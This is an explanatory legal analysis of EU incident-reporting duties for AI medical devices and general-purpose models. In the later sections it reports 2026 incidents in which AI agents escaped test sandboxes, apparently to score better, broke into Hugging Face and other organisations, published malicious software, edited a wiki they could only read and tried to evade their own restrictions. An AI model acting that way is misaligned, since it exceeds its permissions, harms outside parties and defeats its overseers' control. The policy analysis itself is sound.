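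The manufacturer retrains the model on more scans of gradual narrowing. It had not planned this change in its original assessment, so the notified body checks the new version against both laws in one procedure. The final report to the device authority should include the ethnic pattern as well as the deaths and injuries, because that authority evaluates the risk partly by the population affected. Otherwise each authority would know about only the harm to patients or only the discrimination, and neither would know that both had the same cause.

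### What recall studies show

Device law also offers some evidence, mostly American, of what happens after an AI product fails. In the United States a "recall" includes a repair or software update at the customer's site, so its nearest European equivalent is a field safety corrective action.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls in total, counting each device in each recall separately. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions.

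About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all devices cleared by the same route. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because a device cleared in 2023 can't yet have had a late recall. But the study's survival analysis, which allows for different lengths of follow-up, also shows that the risk is highest early on. It estimates that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk falls in the first year. A manufacturer that reviews its monitoring data only once a year may find out about many faults late.

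Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Another explanation may be that large companies have more customers to notice faults and more staff to report them. Recall data can't separate these explanations.

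The study provides less evidence on whether corrections work. When it ended, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. A US recall stays open until the FDA formally terminates it, so manufacturers may have repaired some of these devices long before then. The study did not test whether corrected devices performed better. It also left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, and those updates may include many successful repairs.

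In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, for field safety notices about 903 AI devices on the FDA's list. After removing duplicates and irrelevant notices, they had 179 notices about 39 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in the United States, after a median of 458 days.

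Of the 25 devices that appeared only in the European notices, seven (28%) had a US recall, compared with 22 of the 826 devices (2.7%) that appeared in neither the notices nor the FDA's database of adverse events. This suggests that the same faults often appear in both Europe and the US. It doesn't show that European notices give early warning of US recalls, because the study counted all notices up to August 2024, and some may have followed a recall or announced the same correction. The 22 recalled devices that appeared in neither source make up half of all the recalled devices, so a manufacturer can't rely on public reports to reveal a fault.

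The link between clinical validation and recall was less clear here than in the earlier study. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjustment for other factors, the estimated effect of missing information about such studies was small and uncertain (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). Problems with how people used the device had a stronger association with recall (3.33, 0.97 to 10.71). If that association is real, retraining a model will often be the wrong correction, and clearer instructions or a different screen may help more.

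European manufacturers can learn from these studies which faults to look for and when. The studies can't provide a European recall rate, because both start from the FDA's list and so miss every device sold only in Europe. The routes to market also differ, since most AI devices in the United States take one that doesn't require prospective tests on people, while European law requires a clinical evaluation. Neither study's categories identify unequal performance between groups of patients. The Dutch manufacturer's fault would count as a diagnostic error, with no indication that the software mainly failed patients of Asian origin.

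## What must developers of the most capable models report?

Device law and Article 73 of the AI Act both set deadlines in days for reporting a serious incident. Article 55(1)(c), which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, sets none, although it is the only incident duty in the Act that already binds companies in practice. It applies to few companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that chapter of the Code of Practice, includes a statement by the experts who chaired its drafting, who assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have the duty. The chapter sets deadlines, but only for companies that have signed up to it.

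### What Article 55 requires

act legal quotes the Act as requiring a provider to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The provider must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act doesn't specify when the provider should also report to a national authority. The most obvious case is harm caused through a system that the authority supervises, such as a grid controller built on a general-purpose model.

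To keep track of incidents, a provider has to look for them instead of waiting for complaints, and it has to keep records before anything goes wrong. According to the Code's recitals, information about what led up to an incident is often scattered, and some of it may be lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the harm.

The provider must also report "possible corrective measures". Read literally, this covers measures the provider could take as well as those it has chosen. The Code is narrower, covering only what the signatory has done or intends to do. If a provider could either withdraw a model or add a filter, and adds the filter, the Act's wording gives the AI Office a reason to ask about withdrawal. The obligation to carry out corrective measures comes from Article 55(1)(b), which requires the provider to mitigate systemic risks, and not from Article 55(1)(c) itself.

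A model provider can borrow the reasoning about indirect causes in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73, but the draft's 24-hour limits don't apply to models.

### What counts as a serious incident with a model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adapt the definition in Article 3(49) to models, so that any incident or malfunctioning of a model counts as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the same four harms. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

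The AI Office considers that the duty also extends beyond the four harms to serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. These include theft of the model's parameters and cases where the model itself transfers them out of storage. On this view, a provider must report such breaches even if it has not signed the Code. The AI Office reasons that a breach may affect two other duties in Article 55, to mitigate systemic risks and to keep the model secure.

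This explains why the AI Office would want the reports, but hardly why the Act requires them, since Article 3(49) doesn't list breaches. A developer could call the theft of its model's parameters serious harm to its own property, although it still has the original. A court might accept this wider reading because nobody can recall stolen parameters, so a report made only after actual harm would come too late. It might equally hold that lawmakers would have listed breaches if they had wanted to include them.

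The guidelines and the Code may also differ on whose systems must be breached for an incident to count. The guidelines' phrase "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" suggests attacks on the developer. The Code covers any serious breach that the model's involvement directly or indirectly led to, which seems to include a break-in at another company by an agent running on the model. The Code's glossary doesn't define when a breach is serious.

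Neither text requires a developer to report a near miss on its own. But a report on an actual incident must include any connected patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify a model's systemic risks. If a near miss suggests that the risks of one of its models are not acceptable, a signatory may have to reassess its Framework, the document that describes how it manages those risks, even if the near miss involved a similar model from another developer. Signatories must send the AI Office any updated Framework within five business days of its approval, with a log of what changed and why, and the Office may learn of a near miss that way.

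Security events count as incidents, rather than near misses, at an earlier stage. The Code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised *access* to securely stored parameters, so an intruder who reaches them but copies nothing may already have caused a reportable breach.

The Code's incident duty covers a model's whole lifecycle, which in the European Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage in which a model gains its general abilities. A signatory should therefore report a serious incident that occurs during pre-release testing. A non-signatory has a stronger argument that it need not, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But even if customers never use a model directly, the Commission treats it as being on the market if the developer uses it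 in internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

### Harm through another company's product

Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose model for a recipe app, and the app's advice on preserving food puts customers in hospital. A recipe app isn't a high-risk system, so its maker wouldn't have to report the incident under Article 73, even after December 2027. The model's developer would have to report it under Article 55 because the model indirectly caused serious harm to health. If the app were high-risk, both companies would have to report.

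The EU incident duties fall on the model's legal provider, which is normally the developer if it supplies the model in the EU. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the developer is also the provider if it supplies the model to an app maker abroad who then sells the app in the EU. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, the app maker becomes the model's provider, so a small company may have the same incident duties as a frontier developer.

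Under the Commission's rough test, a company that modifies a model also becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level. The original developer therefore nearly always remains responsible for reporting, even when another company's fine-tuning introduced the fault and the developer knows little about it.

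Article 55 also does not require the app maker to tell the developer what happened. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26%, and a government agency 10%. A model developer is usually a step further from the user than a manufacturer.

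Measure 9.1 of the Code requires signatories to check outside sources for incidents, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, app makers and other third parties to report incidents, by telling them about any direct channels to the developer or the authorities. A developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download may have no other way to learn of incidents, since it can't see what happens on other people's computers. It still has the same duty as other developers, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

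### Contents and deadlines

Under Measures 9.2 and 9.3, the first report must contain the following, to the best of the signatory's knowledge:

- the start and end dates of the incident
- the harm, and the victim or affected group
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available material on the model's involvement
- what the signatory has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

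The final report adds a root-cause analysis and any patterns from monitoring that are connected to the incident. If the signatory doesn't yet know something, it must say so in the report.

The deadlines largely match the outer limits for high-risk systems:

| Type of harm | First report under the Code | Outer limit under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
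| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | None, unless it leads to another harm in this table |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

Because of the difference in the last row, if a model discriminates against people in six member states, the maker of a recruitment system built on it may have two days to report, while the model's developer has fifteen.

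The Code is clearer than Article 73 about when the reporting period starts. The period starts when the signatory becomes aware "of the involvement of their model in the incident", so a news story about a harmful chatbot doesn't start it if nobody at the company knows which model the chatbot uses. Reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report, but a company that only suspects involvement is arguably not "aware" of it. The sensible reading is that the period starts on the day the suspicion becomes reasonable, because otherwise a report based on suspicion would have no deadline.

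These are maximum periods, although the Code allows later reports "in exceptional circumstances". Commitment 9 repeats the words "without undue delay", so a signatory that has all seven items on day three shouldn't wait until day fifteen.

While an incident is unresolved, the signatory must update its report at least every four weeks. It must send the final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The signatory makes that judgement itself, so it could stop the updates by declaring an incident resolved too early.

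A signatory may cover several similar serious incidents in one series of reports, provided it meets the deadlines for the first. This doesn't allow for adding up small harms, because each incident must still be serious on its own.

Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep their records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

### The Commission's template

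The November 2025 reporting template has fields for the information in Commitment 9. Digital Policy Alert describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), so a company that hasn't signed the Code can use it too. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission said the template was meant to make reporting consistent and transparent and to help with the Code's commitments. The template apparently has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last, since act legal remarks that one would expect such a field. A provider should therefore put the report's status and the date of any previous report at the top.

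The Commission also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with data protection law, where notifying a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The statement protects only the act of reporting. If the facts in the report show that a developer ignored three earlier warnings, the AI Office can still act on them, and a court hearing a victim's claim can draw its own conclusions.

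### A recipe app in March 2027

In this invented example, a developer that has signed the Code supplies a model, first released in 2026, to the maker of a French recipe app.

On Monday 1 March, a developer's employee who monitors the news reads that three people in Lyon are in hospital with botulism. They had kept garlic in oil at room temperature for weeks, as an app advised. The next day, the app's maker confirms that the advice came from the developer's model. The developer is now aware of its model's involvement and has until 17 March to report the serious harm to health.

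One of the patients dies on Monday 8 March. The Code's limit for reporting a death is ten days from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, so the safest deadline is now Friday 12 March. The developer sends its first report to the AI Office on 9 March. The report describes the three cases and the death, includes the app's request and the model's answer, and states that the cause is still unknown. In it, the developer also says it has blocked advice on storing food for long periods and recommends that health authorities look for further cases.

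On 24 March the developer learns that two more people, in Belgium, fell ill after using another app built on the same model. It includes these cases in its first update, which is due by 6 April. By then it has found that the model tends to leave out warnings about refrigeration when an app asks for short answers. It searches its logs and finds 140 similar answers with no known illness. Each is a near miss that it would not have to report separately, but the pattern belongs in the reports on the serious incident.

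By Friday 30 April the developer has replaced the faulty version everywhere and reassessed the related risks, and both app makers have warned their users. The developer considers the incident resolved, so it doesn't have to send the update that would have been due on 4 May. The final report is due by 29 June, and the developer sends it on 18 June with the root-cause analysis. It keeps that file until at least 18 June 2032.

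### What binds a company outside the Code

Meta has not accepted these deadlines, because it declined to sign the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. A developer that doesn't sign still has the duty in Article 55, but must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission expects it to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. A developer that signs the Code without the Safety and Security chapter is in the same position on incidents.

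The Code's ten-day limit for reporting a death doesn't bind a company that hasn't signed it, and a voluntary code can't become law just because most of the industry follows it. But a non-signatory that took 30 days would still need a specific reason for the other 20, because Article 73 sets the same limit for high-risk systems in binding law and competitors with similar models meet it. The Commission could remove the doubt by approving the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity throughout the EU.

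The Code states that adherence isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory that reports a death on day twelve has broken the Code, but it has broken Article 55 only if the delay was undue. A report on day nine could also be too late under Article 55 if the company knew everything on day two.

Signing the Code has two lasting practical benefits. The Commission concentrates on whether the signatory follows the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments the signatory has carried out. As the Commission had promised, for the first year only (until August 2026), the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

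### Compared with reporting in other industries

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make. For models, the EU has chosen as follows:

| Design choice | The EU's model duty |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Mainly accountability, with some learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, to the regulator |
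| Type of incident | Safety, rights and security together |
| Stage of harm | Actual harm, plus security breaches |
| Enforcement | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | None, though confidentiality rules apply |
| Action after a report | No fixed procedure |

The most contentious of these choices is sending reports to a body that can punish the company. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely achieve both accountability and learning, because people who fear a penalty report less. In American aviation, pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

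But a similar voluntary system for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, so they may behave more like the railways than the airlines. There is also some evidence that mandatory reporting works. One study cited in the paper found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. The EU's choice of a mandatory system therefore seems right for rare and serious incidents.

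Mandatory reporting is less suited to near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm, and they note broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting one. The EU could keep the mandatory duty as it is and add a voluntary channel for near misses, run by a body that cannot impose fines.

The paper also shows how companies exploit loose definitions. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Companies could exploit the Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches in a similar way, because it leaves the word "serious" undefined.

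Article 55 doesn't give the AI Office a deadline like the seven days that national authorities have. The Office can ask for more information, evaluate the model or request corrective measures, but it doesn't have to. Neither Article 55 nor Commitment 9 requires it to share what it learns. If one developer reports that users have found a way around a common type of safety filter, other developers who use that type may not find out until their own filters fail.

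## Did the 2026 incidents trigger the EU duties?

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers and used outside websites without permission. None of these incidents clearly caused one of the four harms that make an incident "serious" under the AI Act. The break-in at the company Hugging Face was probably still reportable, because the AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches and because OpenAI had already released one of the two models involved. The case that the others had to be reported is weaker, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers accidents during testing.

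### What happened

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, acting autonomously throughout. Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to do better on the test.

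Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations, also during tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

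Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's edited DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. The agents stored results on the wiki and left links, answers and hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site. The agents had permission to read the wiki but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), which puts the number of posts at about 18,000.

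The facts are least certain for RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, partly by trying to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. OpenAI could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaw, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

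### What the companies told the AI Office

| Incident | Who made it public | Notice to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Yes, apparently before OpenAI's public statement |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic on 30 July | Yes, apparently before publication |
| German wiki | Outside researchers on 4 September | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |

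A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both providers had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public learned of them. This remark, quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, is the evidence for the two early notices.

If the incidents triggered the EU duties, OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face was probably in time. If OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face's statement of 16 July, a notice sent before its own statement of 21 July met the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Whether Anthropic met the limit depends on when it discovered its breaches, which go back to April.

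Published accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission. When reporters asked about the incident on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission was fully aware of it and had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he declined to say when the report had arrived. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, and The Next Web, in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, took him to mean a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki incident.

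Regnier's words, as quoted in the press, do not identify the incident, so he may have been referring to the Hugging Face report. OpenAI may also have mentioned the wiki in an update to that report, because the Code lets a signatory cover several similar incidents in one series of reports. Euractiv's version is somewhat more credible because it is later and its journalist had just asked the Commission about OpenAI's reporting. But the Commission spokesperson it cites confirmed only that there was no formal report on RubyGems, and Euractiv gives no source for its claim about the wiki.

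Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki incident for weeks before saying anything publicly. If the incident was reportable and OpenAI also waited weeks before telling the AI Office, it would have missed the Code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach, and perhaps the 15-day limit for serious harm to property or fundamental rights.

OpenAI might also have found both incidents sooner. As Hennis points out, the Code's measure on post-market monitoring lists software repositories and public forums among the places a signatory may watch for patterns of use. RubyGems is a software repository, and a wiki that anyone can edit is much like a public forum. But the measure lets signatories choose among several methods, so a company that watched neither has not necessarily broken the Code.

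### Which of the four harms occurred?

Published accounts of these incidents mention no deaths, injuries or damage to critical infrastructure. The two harms in Article 3(49) left to consider are serious harm to property or the environment and infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights.

The agents harmed Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test, but Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. The damage would not be serious under the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, because servers can still serve their purpose once their owner has secured them after an intrusion.

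The argument from fundamental rights is better, but it depends on facts that are not public. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (2026) reports that the agents took data and passwords from Hugging Face. Personal data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If some of the data belonged to identifiable people, the break-in may have infringed data protection law, which is enough on a literal reading of Article 3(49)(c). The Commission could not easily rely on that reading, because its own draft adds a threshold of scale. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) also notes that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

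The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's three breaches. Malicious software on 15 systems could have done serious damage, but a risk of damage alone does not make an event a "serious incident" under Article 3(49).

The Next Web reports that nothing was stolen from the wiki and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Hennis finds that the event does not fit easily into any of the four harms. Removing the edits was a nuisance, but the wiki was dormant, so the edits are unlikely to have disrupted much work.

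The RubyGems incident is at most a near miss, which OpenAI would not have to report. If OpenAI's account is right, its agents used a public service roughly as anyone might. If the researchers are right, the agents also attempted an intrusion, but no published account describes any resulting harm.

Any duty to report these incidents therefore depends mainly on the AI Office's view that serious cybersecurity breaches also count. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations fit the Code's broad wording on such breaches. They fit the narrower wording of the Commission's guidelines less easily, because Hugging Face's servers are not OpenAI's infrastructure. But the agents had broken out of OpenAI's sandbox before they reached Hugging Face. That was a failure of the developer's security around its model, so the Hugging Face incident arguably falls within the guidelines too.

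The wiki incident is harder to fit into this category. The agents edited a site they had permission only to read. That is a kind of breach, but a company could reasonably conclude that unwanted edits to a dormant site are not a serious one.

Because the guidelines are not binding, even the Hugging Face case is open to dispute. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the Act's definition arguably would not cover the attack. Both views can be correct if the attack falls outside the four harms but within the Commission's addition of cybersecurity breaches. If a court rejected that addition, a company would have no legal duty to report a break-in by its own agents unless the victim suffered one of the four harms.

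Hennis suggests that OpenAI may have been willing to report an incident below the threshold because a report under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing. A narrow reading of the definition would also have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public promise to disclose more.

### Does the Act apply when a test goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have another defence. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released.

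Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers have argued on this basis that the Act does not cover the incidents. The wording supports them, because the exclusion depends on what the developer is doing and whether it has released the model, and it has no exception for tests that harm someone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports them, since it leaves out pre-release research models.

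Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, quotes a Commission official who takes a different view. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

Two good arguments support this position. The first is that breaking into another company is not "testing" in any ordinary sense, even if it begins during a test. The second rests on the exclusion's purpose. Lawmakers could exempt laboratory work because it normally exposes nobody outside the laboratory, and they kept tests "in real world conditions" within the Act. Once agents are loose on the internet, outsiders are exposed to them as they would be to a product.

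But the official's test does not appear in the Act. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and an agent breaking into a server is not a supply. The rule on real-world tests does not apply either, because the Act defines these as planned trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI never planned to test its agents on Hugging Face.

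The Commission has a stronger argument, at least for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and Article 2(8) exempts only activity before release, so it no longer covers tests of that model. OpenAI could reply that it was testing Sol without the filters that customers' requests pass through, and that the unreleased model did most of the damage. Neither reply is convincing, because the filters are separate from the model and the definition of a serious incident includes harm that a model causes indirectly or together with others.

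On this reasoning, the next incident may not be reportable. If OpenAI had run the same test with only its unreleased model, the agents could have done the same damage, but the lawyers' reading of Article 2(8) would be much harder to rebut. The duty would then depend on whether the experiment happened to include a product already on sale.

For Anthropic, the answer depends on which of the three models it had released when each breach occurred. The answer is less clear if a company releases a model in May and discovers in July that the model broke into someone's systems during a test in April. The test itself was excluded, but by July the company has a model on the market and knows of an incident that the model caused. Article 55(1)(c) does not require the incident to have happened after release. The better view is that the company should report it, because the incident is evidence about a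 model that customers are now using.

Article 55(1)(b) also supports the Commission's position, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its release and use. One can reconcile this with Article 2(8) by reading the duty as starting at release but covering risks that arose from the model's earlier development. On that reading, a model that never reaches the market never comes under Article 55, however dangerous its development was.

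Both companies have signed the Code, so they have promised to report serious incidents that occur during testing, even if Article 2(8) frees them from a legal duty. But if Article 55 does not apply to a test, failing to report such an incident would not break the law, although the Commission may trust the company less.

The testing exclusion applies where escapes may be most likely. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers' internal models are usually more capable than the ones they sell, and that developers may run them with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the limits of what the models can do. Their article concerns American state laws, under which the reporting duty is also doubtful, but the same is true in the EU. They argue that transparency laws should focus less on the models companies release and more on those they run internally.

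In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before emailing a general government inbox. Article 55 does not limit the reporting duty to incidents in Europe. If a model sold in Europe causes a death in Australia, the provider should probably tell the AI Office, because the same model could cause one in Europe. But an incident abroad will seldom meet point (c) of the definition, which requires an infringement of obligations under EU law.

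### What the AI Office has asked

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that exercises those powers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 providers, as ABC Color reported, so the requests were not about particular incidents. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

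Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests to the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, on 9 October. They covered model security, including whether developers run models in environments they cannot break out of, as well as external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. In the same speech, she mentioned losses of control over agents at Google DeepMind and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico.

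Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and the AI Office sent its requests because it found those documents insufficient.

The investigation that the press reported in October was probably only an examination of the companies' documents and their answers to the general requests made in August, because in November Virkkunen described those requests in the same terms as in October and presented questions about specific incidents as a new step. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible.

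The specific questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. Virkkunen revealed them to Portuguese journalists in Lisbon the following week, and Diário de Notícias quotes her at most length. The AI Office wants to know:

- how many incidents there have been
- what kinds of incident occurred in Europe
- which models caused them
- how the companies have corrected their practices since

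A first report under the Code should already name the model and describe the corrective measures, so the questions suggest that the reports were incomplete or that some incidents had not been reported. Virkkunen described both problems. She said the Commission had received reports but lacked the full picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

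A company cannot report an incident it does not know about. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had attacked and the developers themselves. Outside researchers were the first to publish accounts of the wiki and RubyGems incidents. Such cases give the AI Office reason to ask how developers monitor their agents, as well as why they did not report.

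Virkkunen also told the journalists that the companies always have to report an incident to the Commission, but Article 55 requires this only for serious incidents. The AI Office can ask about other incidents, but it cannot penalise a company for not reporting them.

The questions of 6 November are the latest publicly known enforcement step. It is unclear whether they were a formal request under Article 91 or an informal follow-up.

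### From questions to the recall of a model

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission three sets of powers over providers of general-purpose models. So far it has publicly used only those in Article 91.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance, or when the scientific panel shows that it needs them | Requests of 24 August, and perhaps the questions of 6 November |
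| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and to its source code | When the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | None |
| 93 | Request compliance or risk-reduction measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | When "necessary and appropriate" | None |

A formal request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Those fines are the main practical difference between answering a request and handing over documents voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done, with no such penalty for omissions. Before sending a request, the AI Office can hold formal talks with the provider, called a "structured dialogue".

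The dispute over testing also matters less because Article 91 lets the Commission request any information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. OpenAI must keep its models on the EU market secure and mitigate their risks. An escape during a test is relevant to both duties if the company uses the same security, monitoring or training methods for the models it sells. The AI Office can therefore ask about the Hugging Face attack even if OpenAI had no duty to report it. However, the Office must first know about the incident, and reports are supposed to inform it.

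If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, these are among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over the most advanced AI models. The Office could use them to check a developer's account of an incident, for example by testing whether GPT-5.6 Sol still tries to leave a sandbox after OpenAI's changes.

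Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

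The provision on compliance measures does not mention Article 55. If a company failed to report a serious incident, the Commission could obtain the missing facts under Article 91 and fine the company, but it could not use the compliance provision to make the company set up a better reporting system. It would have to either evaluate the model and find a serious systemic risk before requesting changes, or persuade the company to offer them. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This may be the most likely outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic, given the size of the AI Office.

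Restriction, withdrawal and recall work best when the developer runs the model on its own servers, as is also true for high-risk systems. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear exactly what they mean for models. A recall would remove the model from every product built on it at the same time, including hospital or emergency software whose users had no part in the incident.

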